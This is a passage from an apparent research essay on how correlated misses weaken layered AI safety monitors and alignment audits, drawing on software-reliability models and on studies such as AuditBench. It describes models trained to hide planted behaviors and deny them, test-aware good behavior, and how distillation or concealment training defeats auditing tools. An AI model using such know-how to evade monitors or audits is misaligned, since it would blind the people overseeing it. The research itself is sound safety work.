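| 10 | 6.0% | about 3 in a billion |

In the two-layer formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. The second monitor catches 86% of all failures but only 34% of those the first one misses, because about two-thirds of those misses are hard. A failure that gets past the first two monitors has a 98% chance of being hard, so the third monitor's residual catch rate is only 7%.

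A majority vote is even less effective here. Three monitors that raise an alarm only when at least two agree would miss 10.6% of failures. Adding more monitors would bring the miss rate close to 10% but never below it, because most of the monitors would nearly always miss the hard failures. Eckhardt and Lee showed that a majority vote can get worse as the number of versions grows if more than half of all possible versions fail on some inputs.

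Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how much their result could matter for highly reliable software. In one example, each version fails on about one input in 5,000. A majority vote among five versions would reduce failures by a factor of about 100, but if the versions failed independently, the factor would be more than 100,000. Getting below one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, instead of the five needed under independence. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the distribution of difficulty for this example because nobody had measured one.

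Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) note in their review, *Modelling software design diversity*, that estimating q for even one input would require many independently developed programs. The formula also describes the average over all possible pairs, so two particular monitors could still miss entirely different failures, either by luck or because someone chose the second to make up for the first's weaknesses.

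### Using different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both layers come from the same population, so whatever is hard for one is likely to be hard for the other. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens if the teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or different ways of testing their code.

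Let a(x) be the share of layers built with method A that would miss failure x, and b(x) the share built with method B. A randomly chosen layer of each kind will both miss x with probability a(x)b(x). Averaging over all failures gives:

joint miss rate = (mean of a)(mean of b) + covariance of a and b

If A and B are the same method, the covariance is the variance from Eckhardt and Lee's formula. But a covariance can be negative. If the failures that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the two layers will do better than they would if they failed independently.

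For example, suppose each method misses 95% of one tenth of all failures and 5% of the rest, as in the earlier example, but a different tenth may be hard for each method. Each layer still misses 14% of failures, and the joint miss rate depends on how much the hard tenths overlap:

| Share of method A's hard failures that are also hard for B | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2% |
| 10% | 2.0% (the same as under independence) |
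| 50% | 5.2% |
| All | 9.3% |

Even a fairly small overlap in the cases two layers miss removes their advantage over independent layers. Still, two layers that share half of their hard failures miss far fewer cases together than two that share all of them.

More generally, one A layer and one B layer have a joint miss rate no higher than the midpoint between the rates for two A layers and for two B layers. This is because (a(x) − b(x))² can't be negative, so the average of a(x)b(x) can't exceed the midpoint between the averages of a(x)² and b(x)². If two A layers would do as well as two B layers, one of each will do at least as well on average. But if method A is much better than method B, two A layers may still be the best choice.

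Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, extended this reasoning to hardware and illustrated it with invented data on two types of component. The estimated chance that both components fail was 9.1% for two of type A, 7.6% for two of type B and 6.6% for one of each. The mixed pair was the best of the three, but independent failures would have given only 2.9%. Littlewood thought negative correlation might be very rare in practice, though it occurred with checkers and testers in one of the two railway signaling programs.

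Layers that use different methods can still miss the same cases. A probe and a text monitor take very different inputs, but their developers may have trained both on the same examples. Both could also miss the same real failures if their benchmarks leave those failures out.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other industrial systems often represent shared failures with a single number. The beta factor, β, is the probability that when one component fails, a common cause has also disabled the others. Suppose each of two backup pumps has a probability p of failing. The model divides p into a shared part, βp, and a separate part, (1 − β)p. If these probabilities are small, the chance that both pumps fail is approximately:

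joint failure probability = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If each pump fails 1% of the time and 10% of those failures come from a common cause, both pumps fail together about 0.108% of the time, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. The common cause accounts for more than 90% of the joint failures.

The most direct way to estimate β is to calculate, from operating records, the share of component failures in which a common cause also disabled the other components. If this happened in 8 of 100 recorded pump failures, β would be 0.08. Records of joint failures are usually scarce, so engineers also use checklists that score a design on precautions such as physically separating the components. Littlewood cites a 1981 UK Atomic Energy Authority report that claimed some data for values of β between 0.07 and 0.4, though he describes the data as scanty.

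The 1981 report considered a three-component system that works as long as two components do and must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If the components failed independently, each could fail in up to 1.8% of demands. With realistic common causes of failure, that limit drops to about 0.5%.

The beta-factor model is simple enough to use with little data, but it leaves out several things that affect how much another layer adds. Its basic form assumes that a common cause disables every component, but in Knight and Leveson's experiment, most of the inputs that caused shared failures defeated only two or three of the 27 versions. This matters with more than two layers. For the monitors that each miss 14% of failures, a β of about 0.64 gives the correct joint miss rate of 9.3% for two monitors, but it predicts 9.0% for ten, when the correct figure is 6.0%. The model also cannot represent layers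 that together miss fewer cases than independent layers would.

β may also change as the components improve. If better maintenance reduced each pump's failure probability from 1% to 0.2% and β stayed at 0.1, joint failures would fall to about a fifth of their previous level. But if the maintenance prevented only the separate failures, the shared part would remain at 0.1%, β would rise to 0.5, and the pumps would fail together almost as often as before. Littlewood found little hard evidence about which outcome is more realistic. AI developers face the same uncertainty when they improve a monitor, since the extra failures it catches may be ones another layer already caught.

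Finally, β does not indicate which conditions cause the joint failures. R. P. Hughes's 1987 model of hardware failures, which closely resembles Eckhardt and Lee's, represents these conditions explicitly. Some operating environments are more stressful than others, so if one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for a second pump in the same environment too. This kind of model requires failure data from each environment, but unlike a single value of β estimated under the old conditions, it can predict what will happen if the system encounters stressful environments more often.

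### Gains despite dependence

Experiments have consistently found that using several versions helps on average, even though the versions do not fail independently. Knight and Leveson's reply compares the average failure rates of single versions with those of three-version systems that use a majority vote:

| Experiment | Single version | Three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.07% | 0.004% |
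| NASA | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Kelly (UCLA) | 27% | 20% |

Using three versions reduced failures by a factor of roughly 18 in Knight and Leveson's experiment and 30 in NASA's. The gain in Kelly's experiment was much smaller, but dependence between versions may not have been the main reason. Even if the three versions had been independent, with each failing 27% of the time, the majority would still have been wrong about 18% of the time. Miss rates for AI safety layers are often closer to the failure rates in Kelly's experiment than to those in NASA's, so the large gains in the other two experiments are a poor guide to how much another monitor would help.

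In their 2001 review, Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment with professional programmers in which adding a backup version prevented about 70% of the failures that the main version would have caused. They consider this encouraging because making one version that much more reliable might have cost more than writing the backup, since each additional round of testing and repair tends to achieve less than the one before. But they found too little public data to tell whether building a second version was generally the better use of money. They also note that software projects vary widely in quality, so a second version helps protect against the first being unusually bad.

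These are averages, and results for particular combinations varied widely. Some of the possible three-version systems from Knight and Leveson's 27 programs were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. A developer therefore has to test the actual combination, which is difficult if failures must be very rare. According to the 2001 review, showing with 99% confidence that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands takes about 4,600 demands without a failure, and showing that it fails at most once in 10,000 takes about 46,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no feasible experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability levels required of life-critical software.

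More recent guidance on self-driving vehicles reaches similar conclusions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, write that the gains from diversity can be significant but are usually well below what they would be if components failed independently. They recommend using different training data, model designs and sensors, and using experiments, where possible, to estimate how often components fail together. In their tests with a small radio-controlled car, one model classified the car's position as a straight or a corner, then handed the steering to a model specialized for it. This worked significantly better than a single model in initial offline tests, but the classifier sometimes chose the wrong specialist.

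## Does the gap between benchmark and reality make layers miss together?

The gap can make layers miss together if several detectors score well on a benchmark because they pick up the same artifact. All of them will then do worse than expected on real failures that lack the artifact, so they will miss the same failures much more often than their benchmark results suggest.

### A model of a shared artifact

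The following model is only an illustration with made-up numbers. Every failure in a benchmark has some artifact, but only a share g of real failures have it. Each detector has a catch rate c for failures with the artifact and a lower catch rate d for failures without it. Within each of these two groups, the detectors miss failures independently, so the chance that they all miss one is the product of their individual miss rates. With ∏ standing for a product over all the detectors:

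real joint miss rate = g · ∏(1 − cᵢ) + (1 − g) · ∏(1 − dᵢ)

Suppose there are three detectors, each with c = 0.8 and d = 0.1, and half of real failures have the artifact. The share of failures that all three miss is 0.2³, or 0.8%, on the benchmark and 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 36.9%, in reality.

Lower individual catch rates explain only part of the difference. Each detector misses 20% of benchmark failures and 55% of real ones. If the detectors missed real failures independently, about 16.6% (0.55³) of those failures would get past all three. The other 20 percentage points arise because the detectors do badly on the same half of the failures. A developer who knew each detector's true catch rate but assumed independence would therefore underestimate the joint miss rate by more than half.

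The artifact can also lead a developer to choose the wrong fourth detector:

| Defense | Joint miss rate on the benchmark | Joint miss rate in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Three detectors that use the artifact | 0.8% | 36.9% |
| The same three and a fourth of the same kind | 0.16% | 32.9% |
| The same three and one that catches 40% of all failures without using the artifact | 0.48% | 22.1% |

The detector that catches 40% of benchmark failures adds more to the first three detectors than the one that catches 80%. Like the first three, the 80% detector relies on the artifact, and nearly all the real failures that get past them lack it, so it catches only about 11% of those failures. The other detector does not use the artifact and still catches 40% of them.

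Correlation raises the joint miss rate by the largest factor when the benchmark is fairly representative of real failures. If 90% of real failures have the artifact, the joint miss rate is 8.0%, which is ten times the benchmark figure and about four times what it would be if the misses were independent. If no real failures have the artifact, the joint miss rate is 72.9%, but the misses are independent because each detector is equally likely to miss any real failure.

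### Why the benchmark cannot reveal the correlation

For two detectors, the model gives a simple formula for the covariance of their misses on real failures:

covariance = g(1 − g)(c₁ − d₁)(c₂ − d₂)

In the example, the covariance is 0.1225, which is a correlation of about 0.5. In the benchmark, every failure has the artifact, so g is 1 and the covariance is zero, however much the detectors depend on the artifact. Adding more failures of the same kind would only make the estimate of zero more precise. The model is a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's result about varying difficulty, in which the benchmark contains only the easy cases.

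Low overlap on a benchmark is weak evidence that layers miss different real failures. Agreement on a benchmark does not prove that layers will agree elsewhere, either. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) derives many predictors from one trained neural network by randomly changing a hidden layer and then adjusting the next layer to compensate. These predictors agree on the data used for the adjustment but can disagree on other data. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured overlap among seven safeguards and concluded that it depends on the particular combination of safeguards, adversary and protected model.

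Researchers would need a representative set of real failures, and a way to recognize the artifact in them, to estimate g directly. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that researchers often don't know whether a model's naturally occurring behavior is misaligned.

### Why different teams' detectors might use the same artifact

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest feature that separates the examples in their training data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of telling white swans from bears. A classifier that uses only color will do well until it has to classify a polar bear. Using shape could work better, but shape is harder to learn.

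To test how strong this tendency is, the researchers made images with a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so a network could use either half to tell the two classes apart. Shuffling the digits among the images reduced the trained networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles didn't change it. The networks had learned to use only the digits, which are simpler. On some synthetic datasets, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less accurate than the others. Combining several networks did not solve the problem.

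An artifact could play the same role as the digits, because a probe may learn the trace left by a short round of extra training more easily than whatever deception looks like inside a model. Two teams that trained probes on the same model organisms could then both end up detecting that trace. This is only a plausible extrapolation, since Shah, Tamuly and colleagues designed their datasets to contain features of very different simplicity and only conjecture that their findings apply more widely. A monitor that is just a general-purpose model with written instructions has not learned from the benchmark, but if its developers tried 50 sets of instructions and kept the one with the highest benchmark score, they could still have selected for sensitivity to the artifact.

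Developers can also train detectors to rely on different features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) proposes training networks one after another, each time removing from the data the main directions that earlier networks used. Combinations of networks trained this way were more robust to simple changes such as random noise. *DIVE* (2024) reports that several methods for making networks differ have had some success against simplicity bias. But random noise is a much milder change than going from planted flaws to real ones, so it is unclear how much these methods would help with a benchmark gap.

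Layers that aren't trained on the benchmark can still become more alike if people use it to improve them. In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams debug before use. They assumed that testers notice every failure in a test suite and fix its cause. If two teams use independently generated suites, their programs still fail independently on any given input. If they use the same suite, the chance that both programs fail on that input, averaged over possible suites, rises by the variance between suites in a tested program's chance of failing on it.

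Suppose a benchmark has a 50% chance of including a given kind of failure. Detectors built using a benchmark that includes it always catch it, and other detectors miss it 80% of the time, so each detector has a 40% chance of missing it. Two detectors both miss it 16% of the time if their teams chose benchmarks independently, but 32% of the time if they used the same benchmark, because then either both teams were prepared for the failure or neither was.

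Popov and Littlewood note that if tests are hard to create but easy to run, giving every team all of them may still be better, because the programs will contain fewer faults even though they become more alike. The same trade-off applies to AI safety, where useful model organisms take a lot of work to build. In December 2025, Anthropic released a replica of one it had found useful, a model with a hidden objective that four teams had investigated in an earlier exercise. It hoped other researchers would use the replica to evaluate auditing techniques. Sharing it makes techniques easier to test and compare, but if many teams also use it to refine their techniques, those techniques may all become good at finding the same kind of flaw.

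### A share of failures or a degree of confidence

So far, g has been the share of real failures that have the artifact. A developer might instead be unsure whether the benchmark results apply to real failures at all. Each detector will catch 80% of real failures if the detectors respond to the flaw itself, but 10% if they respond to an artifact that no real failure has. If g is the developer's probability that the results apply, the same formula gives the expected joint miss rate.

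If g is a credence of 0.5, the expected rate is again 36.9%, but the true rate is either 0.8% or 72.9%. Either all the layers work as measured or all of them fall short, and this would not average out over more real failures. If g is instead a share, and failures have the artifact independently of one another, the chance that ten failures in a row get past all three detectors is about 0.005%. If g is a credence, the chance is about 2%, because there is a 50% chance that the benchmark was misleading about all ten.

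If g is a credence, evidence about one detector is also evidence about the others. When one of the three catches a confirmed real failure, the developer should raise g from 50% to about 89% and expect all three detectors to work better than it had thought. If g is a known share, the catch is evidence that this particular failure had the artifact, but it gives no reason to expect better results on the next one.

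Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use the same reasoning about scientific estimates of catastrophic risks. An estimate is really the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. With X standing for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the original estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

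If a benchmark's results do not transfer to real use, every layer tested on it can be worse than it appeared, so small doubts about the benchmark matter more as the number of layers grows. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all the detectors miss 90% of failures instead of 20%, and that their misses are otherwise independent. The expected miss rate for a single detector rises only from 20% to 20.7%, but the chance that ten detectors all miss the same failure rises from about one in ten million to about 0.35%.

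Uncertainty could also mean that the defense is better than it looks. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but not for extremely small probabilities, because almost any alternative to a one-in-a-billion estimate is higher. They also point out that a second, independent argument makes it less likely that all the arguments are flawed. For a layered defense, this could mean testing the layers on a second benchmark whose failures come from a different process, though that would help much less if the two benchmarks shared an artifact.

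### When layers use different artifacts

A gap between benchmark and reality does not necessarily make layers miss together. Suppose each of the three detectors relies on a different artifact, and each artifact is present in half of real failures, independently of the other two. Each detector still misses 55% of real failures, but the joint miss rate is 16.6% instead of 36.9%. The benchmark results are the same in both cases, because every benchmark failure has all three artifacts, so a developer would need other evidence to tell the cases apart.

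The misses can even be negatively correlated. If one detector does better on failures with an artifact and another does better on failures without it, (c₁ − d₁) and (c₂ − d₂) have opposite signs, so the covariance is negative. Littlewood and Miller hoped that different development methods would produce this kind of negative correlation.

But relying on different artifacts is not enough if real failures tend to lack all of them at once. For example, a probe might detect a trace that a short round of training left in a model's internal activity, while a text monitor detects odd phrasing in the model's answers. If that training produced both artifacts, a model that developed the same flaw in another way might have neither. The two detectors would then miss together as often as if they relied on a single artifact.

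Models' ability to recognize tests could affect even more layers. A model might behave well whenever it detects signs of a test, which would make every check of its behavior less informative. Anthropic tried to make its automated auditing agents' scenarios more realistic by giving the agents system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. In audits for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, this raised the scenarios' average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8% but did not significantly change how often the model cheated. The lack of realism may not have been distorting the results, or the scenarios may have remained too artificial to show a difference.

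### Benchmarks meant to be harder than reality

Researchers sometimes try to make a benchmark harder than the real problem by building a worst-case model organism, a model designed to be as hard as possible to catch or correct. It does not have to closely resemble a real misaligned model, as long as it is harder to deal with. One example is a password-locked model, which hides an ability unless its input contains a password. Researchers use it to test techniques for bringing out hidden abilities. Other examples are the backdoored models that kept their flaw through safety training.

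If a worst-case organism is harder for every layer, a developer can treat the benchmark results as a conservative estimate. Suppose three detectors each catch 40% of failures that have the benchmark's difficult feature and 70% of failures that lack it, with independent misses within each group. If all benchmark failures have the feature but only half of real failures do, all three detectors miss 21.6% of benchmark failures and about 12.2% of real ones. The real misses are still correlated, since independence across all real failures would give 9.1%, but the developer has overestimated the risk.

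Some model organisms are probably harder to audit than real models would be, because their designers can optimize directly against detection, while ordinary training might produce a flaw without any pressure to hide it. Anthropic found that many of the models in AuditBench, its collection of models with hidden behaviors, readily confessed when asked directly, so it trained them further not to confess. A technique that uncovers a behavior despite this training should have less trouble with a model that would admit it.

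Critics say that hoping a test is harder than reality is poor security practice. Defenders answer that researchers should have good reasons to believe it is harder, not just hope so. But those reasons are difficult to check without real cases. A worst-case organism also has to be harder than reality for each technique that researchers test on it, and one that is hard for one technique may be easy for another. Training a model not to confess makes it harder to catch by asking questions, but the same training could leave traces that help a probe.

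Experiments with harmless quirks suggest that difficulty varies in this way. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues trained small language models to have quirks such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, and then tried to identify the quirks with four interpretability techniques. The results depended heavily on the training method, but no ranking of the methods was consistent across techniques, quirks and base models.

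Intuitions about what makes a model organism's quirk harder to identify were also unreliable. Mixing unrelated examples into the training data should hide a quirk better, but in eight comparisons with one technique, it made the quirk clearly harder to identify in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. The most realistic training method, which added the quirk during a stage of the model's normal training, often produced models that were harder to interpret than those made with standard methods, so ordinary planted flaws can't be assumed to be a worst case.

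Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models on the outputs of the quirky ones. One technique identified the quirk in these new models 16.3% of the time on average, compared with 41.1% in the directly trained models. The base models had only about a billion parameters, so larger models with dangerous flaws might behave differently.

Planting a flaw in a model can also unintentionally make the flaw harder to detect. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reexamined 19 quirky models of the same kind. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words, revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. Testing it only on damaged models might lead a researcher to underestimate how well it works on capable ones. Wang and colleagues also point out that an obvious signature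 in a model's internal activity would give some techniques an unfair advantage. So the same benchmark could be harder than reality for one layer and easier for another.

Claims about worst cases are easier to defend when they are narrow. Anthropic reported that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to commit overt sabotage, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. It inferred that its audits before release would detect current Claude models that were overtly trying to sabotage the company. This inference does not cover subtle sabotage, and three successes out of three are statistically compatible with a catch rate as low as about 29%. For a set of layers, the most relevant worst case is a model that its designers have optimized against all of them together, as Bowman proposed for bumpers, because a test model that is hard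 for one layer to catch may still have an artifact that all the others use to detect it.

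## Do auditing tools lean on the same artifacts?

An alignment audit searches a model for hidden or unintended behavior. Auditors can question the model, make it produce text in unusual ways or examine its internal activity. These methods differ greatly, but they could still miss the same flaws. Researchers test nearly all of them on models with planted flaws, so the methods could all depend on how the flaws were planted. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that plant the same flaw in several ways and check which tools still work.

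### How AuditBench works

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others depend on context. A model with Contextual Optimism, for example, gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. All 56 are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that play a fictional assistant named PRISM-4.

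Each behavior appears in four models, because the researchers combined two ways of implanting it with two ways of training the model to hide it. Both ways of implanting it are forms of fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. Transcript-trained models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Document-trained models learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 showed the behavior. These descriptions were enough to make the models act that way without seeing demonstrations.

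Sheshadri and colleagues report that before concealment training, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. For the training, the researchers collected conversations in which a model had confessed and rewrote its answers to remove the confession. The milder version used only the rewritten answers. The stronger version, a method called KTO, also trained the models away from the original confessions and reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

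The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then offered up to ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeded if a separate classifier judged at least one guess correct. The agent could chat with the model in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one extra tool. With 16 runs for each model and configuration, the experiment required more than 11,000 audits.

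### What each tool added

Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the model's answer. With user sampling, it makes the model write the user's next message. With text completion, it has the model continue raw text outside the chat format. The agent could also read conversations that Petri, an open-source automated auditor, had already held with the model. Prefilling, user sampling and text completion each also had a scaffolded version, in which a second AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and returned all the results at once.

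White-box tools read or change a model's internal activity. Besides the logit lens, the researchers tested sparse autoencoders, which break the activity down into interpretable features, and activation oracles, models that describe another model's activity in ordinary language. They also tested two kinds of steering, which pushes the activity in a chosen direction. One kind steered toward honesty, and the other toward the state that confession-like prefills produce.

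| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

White-box tools helped on some kinds of models and hurt on others. On document-trained models with mild concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With strong concealment training, their average was 3.5 percentage points below chat alone on document-trained models and 3.8 points below on transcript-trained models.

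### Behaviors that only some tools revealed

Scaffolded user sampling has a high residual catch rate for Contextual Optimism. Chat alone rarely revealed the behavior, and none of the white-box tools helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent identified it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model with mild concealment training and in 14 of 16 on the corresponding transcript-trained model. When the model wrote the user's part, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to check how the model treated such users.

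But the clue came from the model's fine-tuning data, which involved so many Anthropic employees that the model invented them as users. A model that developed the same favoritism during ordinary training might not tend to invent such users. The tool would then lose the advantage that makes it look complementary to the others, so even the most encouraging result may depend on an artifact.

Petri and ordinary chat each worked better for a different behavior. On the four models that defer to users even when the users are wrong, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's conversations and in 17 with chat alone. On the four models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone.

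If runs on the same behavior succeed or fail independently, a rough estimate from these numbers is that one audit with chat alone plus one with Petri would identify the behavior about 85% of the time, averaged over the two behaviors. Two audits with chat alone would do so 73% of the time, and two with Petri about 85%. The misses of the two kinds of audit are slightly negatively correlated, the pattern Littlewood and Miller hoped for. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose these behaviors to illustrate a contrast, and two audits also get twenty guesses instead of one audit's ten. Over all behaviors, access to Petri lowered the success rate.

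### Models that defeated most of the tools

Very different tools sometimes succeed on the same model. Chat alone succeeded in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained model that is skeptical of AI regulation and had mild concealment training. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, activation oracles to 14, and scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion to 15 each. After any one of the last three, the others could have added little, even though activation oracles use the model's internal activity and the scaffolded tools use only text.

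The tools also got worse together. Their average success rate was 51.3% on document-trained models with mild concealment training but 22.2% on transcript-trained models with strong concealment training. On the latter, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

These averages don't prove that the tools missed the same behaviors. A success rate of 22% over 14 models is equivalent to succeeding on about three models every time. Twelve tools could all succeed on the same three, or on different ones that together cover most of the set. The agent never had two of the extra tools at once, so the experiment didn't measure how well any combination of them works.

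Still, the training method used to implant the behaviors is enough on its own to make misses correlated. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on 86.6% of runs with document-trained models after mild concealment training and 82.6% after strong. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged about 31% on transcript-trained models. Suppose two layers both performed like this, and their misses were independent within each group of models. They would both miss the same behavior about 25% of the time, compared with 18% if all the models were equally hard to audit. The correlation between their misses would be about 0.29.

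One possible reason the tools did badly on the same models is that they shared a development set. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models, all of which had only mild concealment training. In Popov and Littlewood's model, using the same tests to improve several programs makes them more likely to fail on the same inputs, and that could have happened here.

The same agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, also investigated with each tool. If it could not turn a clue into the right hypothesis, the audit failed regardless of which tool had supplied the clue. The agent is therefore a common cause of failure, and the tools might overlap less if a stronger agent or a human auditor used them. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool presents its results may matter less as agents become more capable.

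Finally, the harder models may have shown their behaviors less often. All 56 models showed them more than the original Llama model did, but Szablewski and colleagues point out that AuditBench did not hold the strength of a behavior constant across training methods. Some of the difference between 51.3% and 22.2% could therefore come from weaker behavior instead of better concealment.

### Tools that made the auditor worse

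A tool can reveal something useful and still lower the agent's success rate, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Honesty steering did the most harm, because steered models often confessed to misalignment that they did not have. The agent then used its limited time to investigate these confessions instead of continuing with questions that might have worked.

Petri's conversations had a similar effect. Agents that read summaries of them questioned the model themselves about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model had a self-preservation goal, which agents without Petri almost never considered. Petri's standard scenarios mostly involve opportunities for sabotage, while few of AuditBench's behaviors do, so the results might have been better with scenarios chosen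 to fit those behaviors.

In other cases, the agent had the evidence but misread it. For the model that cheats on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test answers, sparse autoencoders revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. For a model that becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, Petri's summaries described this change directly, but agents interpreted it as flattery.

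Agents also left useful tools unused, never trying plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. Agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time on behaviors that scaffolded text completion reliably revealed in document-trained models. A low success rate can therefore mean that a tool was uninformative or that agents didn't use it properly, and the tool is a poor layer only in the first case.

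### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic may leave a trace that many white-box tools can detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activity of fine-tuned models with that of the models they started from. Amplifying the average difference often made a model reveal its planted behavior. An AI agent with access to these differences inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much better than agents that could only question the model.

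Wang and colleagues later turned the idea into a measure of how natural a planted flaw looks. They take 10,000 ordinary web passages and record the activity of both models on the first five tokens of each. They then average the difference between the two models, translate it into candidate words, and count how many relate to the planted behavior. The passages have nothing to do with the behavior, so a high count means the training left traces of it in the model's activity even on text where the behavior would never appear. They re-examined two published collections of models and, in one, found such traces in models trained on synthetic documents about baking cakes.

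A trace like this fits the idea of a shared artifact. Activation oracles, steering and the logit lens process internal activity in different ways, but all of them could be detecting the same trace. A flaw that emerged gradually during a model's main training might leave a much more diffuse trace. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may therefore be easier to audit than models with naturally occurring flaws.

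An auditor who compares two models to find a flaw also needs one of them to be free of it. Developers can usually keep earlier versions of their own models, but if the flaw developed gradually, an earlier version may have it too. In AuditBench, the sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and logit lens were used without such a comparison, which may partly explain why they performed worse than earlier studies had suggested.

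### The same quirk in many versions

*The Model Organism Lottery* is the most direct test of whether white-box tools respond to the training method. Szablewski and colleagues planted harmless quirks in small models. The first version of their study covered 54 models and four interpretability techniques: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders. They later expanded it to 61 models, plus 96 trained on the outputs of quirky models. They also moved sparse autoencoders to an appendix because these gave little valid signal, and replaced them with the Jacobian lens, a modified logit lens.

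Besides the preference for Italian food, the quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes and a tendency to mention submarines in military contexts. With one exception, all versions of a quirk appeared at rates within six percentage points of a reference version. An AI investigator that read only ordinary outputs could rarely guess the quirk. It could do so for submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left those models out of the main results.

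The tools must respond to at least partly different things. If they all relied on one trace, the same models should be easy for every tool, and the evidence only partly supports that. As the previous section described, no ranking of training methods held across tools, quirks and base models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference in the one quirk the researchers checked, so random variation in training probably doesn't explain why the rankings differ.

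But two changes weakened several tools at once. Adding the quirk during a stage of the model's normal training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for both activation oracles and steering with nearly every quirk and base model. Distillation, which trains a new model on a quirky model's outputs, had a larger effect. The drop described earlier, from 41.1% to 16.3%, was for activation oracles, and steering and both lenses showed similar trends in the models the researchers checked.

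The size of the drop depended on how the original model had learned the quirk. Activation oracles identified it in 28.9% of cases when the original had learned from transcripts, 21.7% when it had learned from documents, and only 5.6% when it had learned from pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on unnatural text gives a model a stylistic signature, which a new model doesn't inherit because it learns only from the quirky model's ordinary-sounding answers. If that is right, the signature is an artifact that all four tools had been using.

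When auditing tools are weak, a shared artifact harms layered defenses more by exaggerating how good each tool is than by making the tools fail together. Suppose two tools both have the activation oracles' average accuracy, and half of real flaws resemble the directly trained models and the other half resemble the distilled ones. The formula for a shared artifact then gives a correlation of less than 0.1. Each tool would miss about 71% of flaws, and about 52% would get past both, compared with 51% if their misses were independent. The correlation would matter much more for tools that work well on the benchmark.

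Comparison with a clean model, which all four techniques in the main results used, also had a large effect. Without it, activation oracles and the logit lens did considerably worse, and the pattern across training methods changed. For the Italian food quirk, oracles that examined a model alone were about equally accurate for every training method, while the accuracy of oracles that examined its differences from a clean model varied widely. This is consistent with the differences containing traces of the training method as well as the quirk.

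### Damaged and leaking models

Planting a flaw in a model can disrupt other auditing methods besides the logit lens, including questioning the model. Wang and colleagues examined 80 models from the Pando collection, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no". They gave no explanation when asked to explain a decision, so questioning failed for a reason unrelated to concealment.

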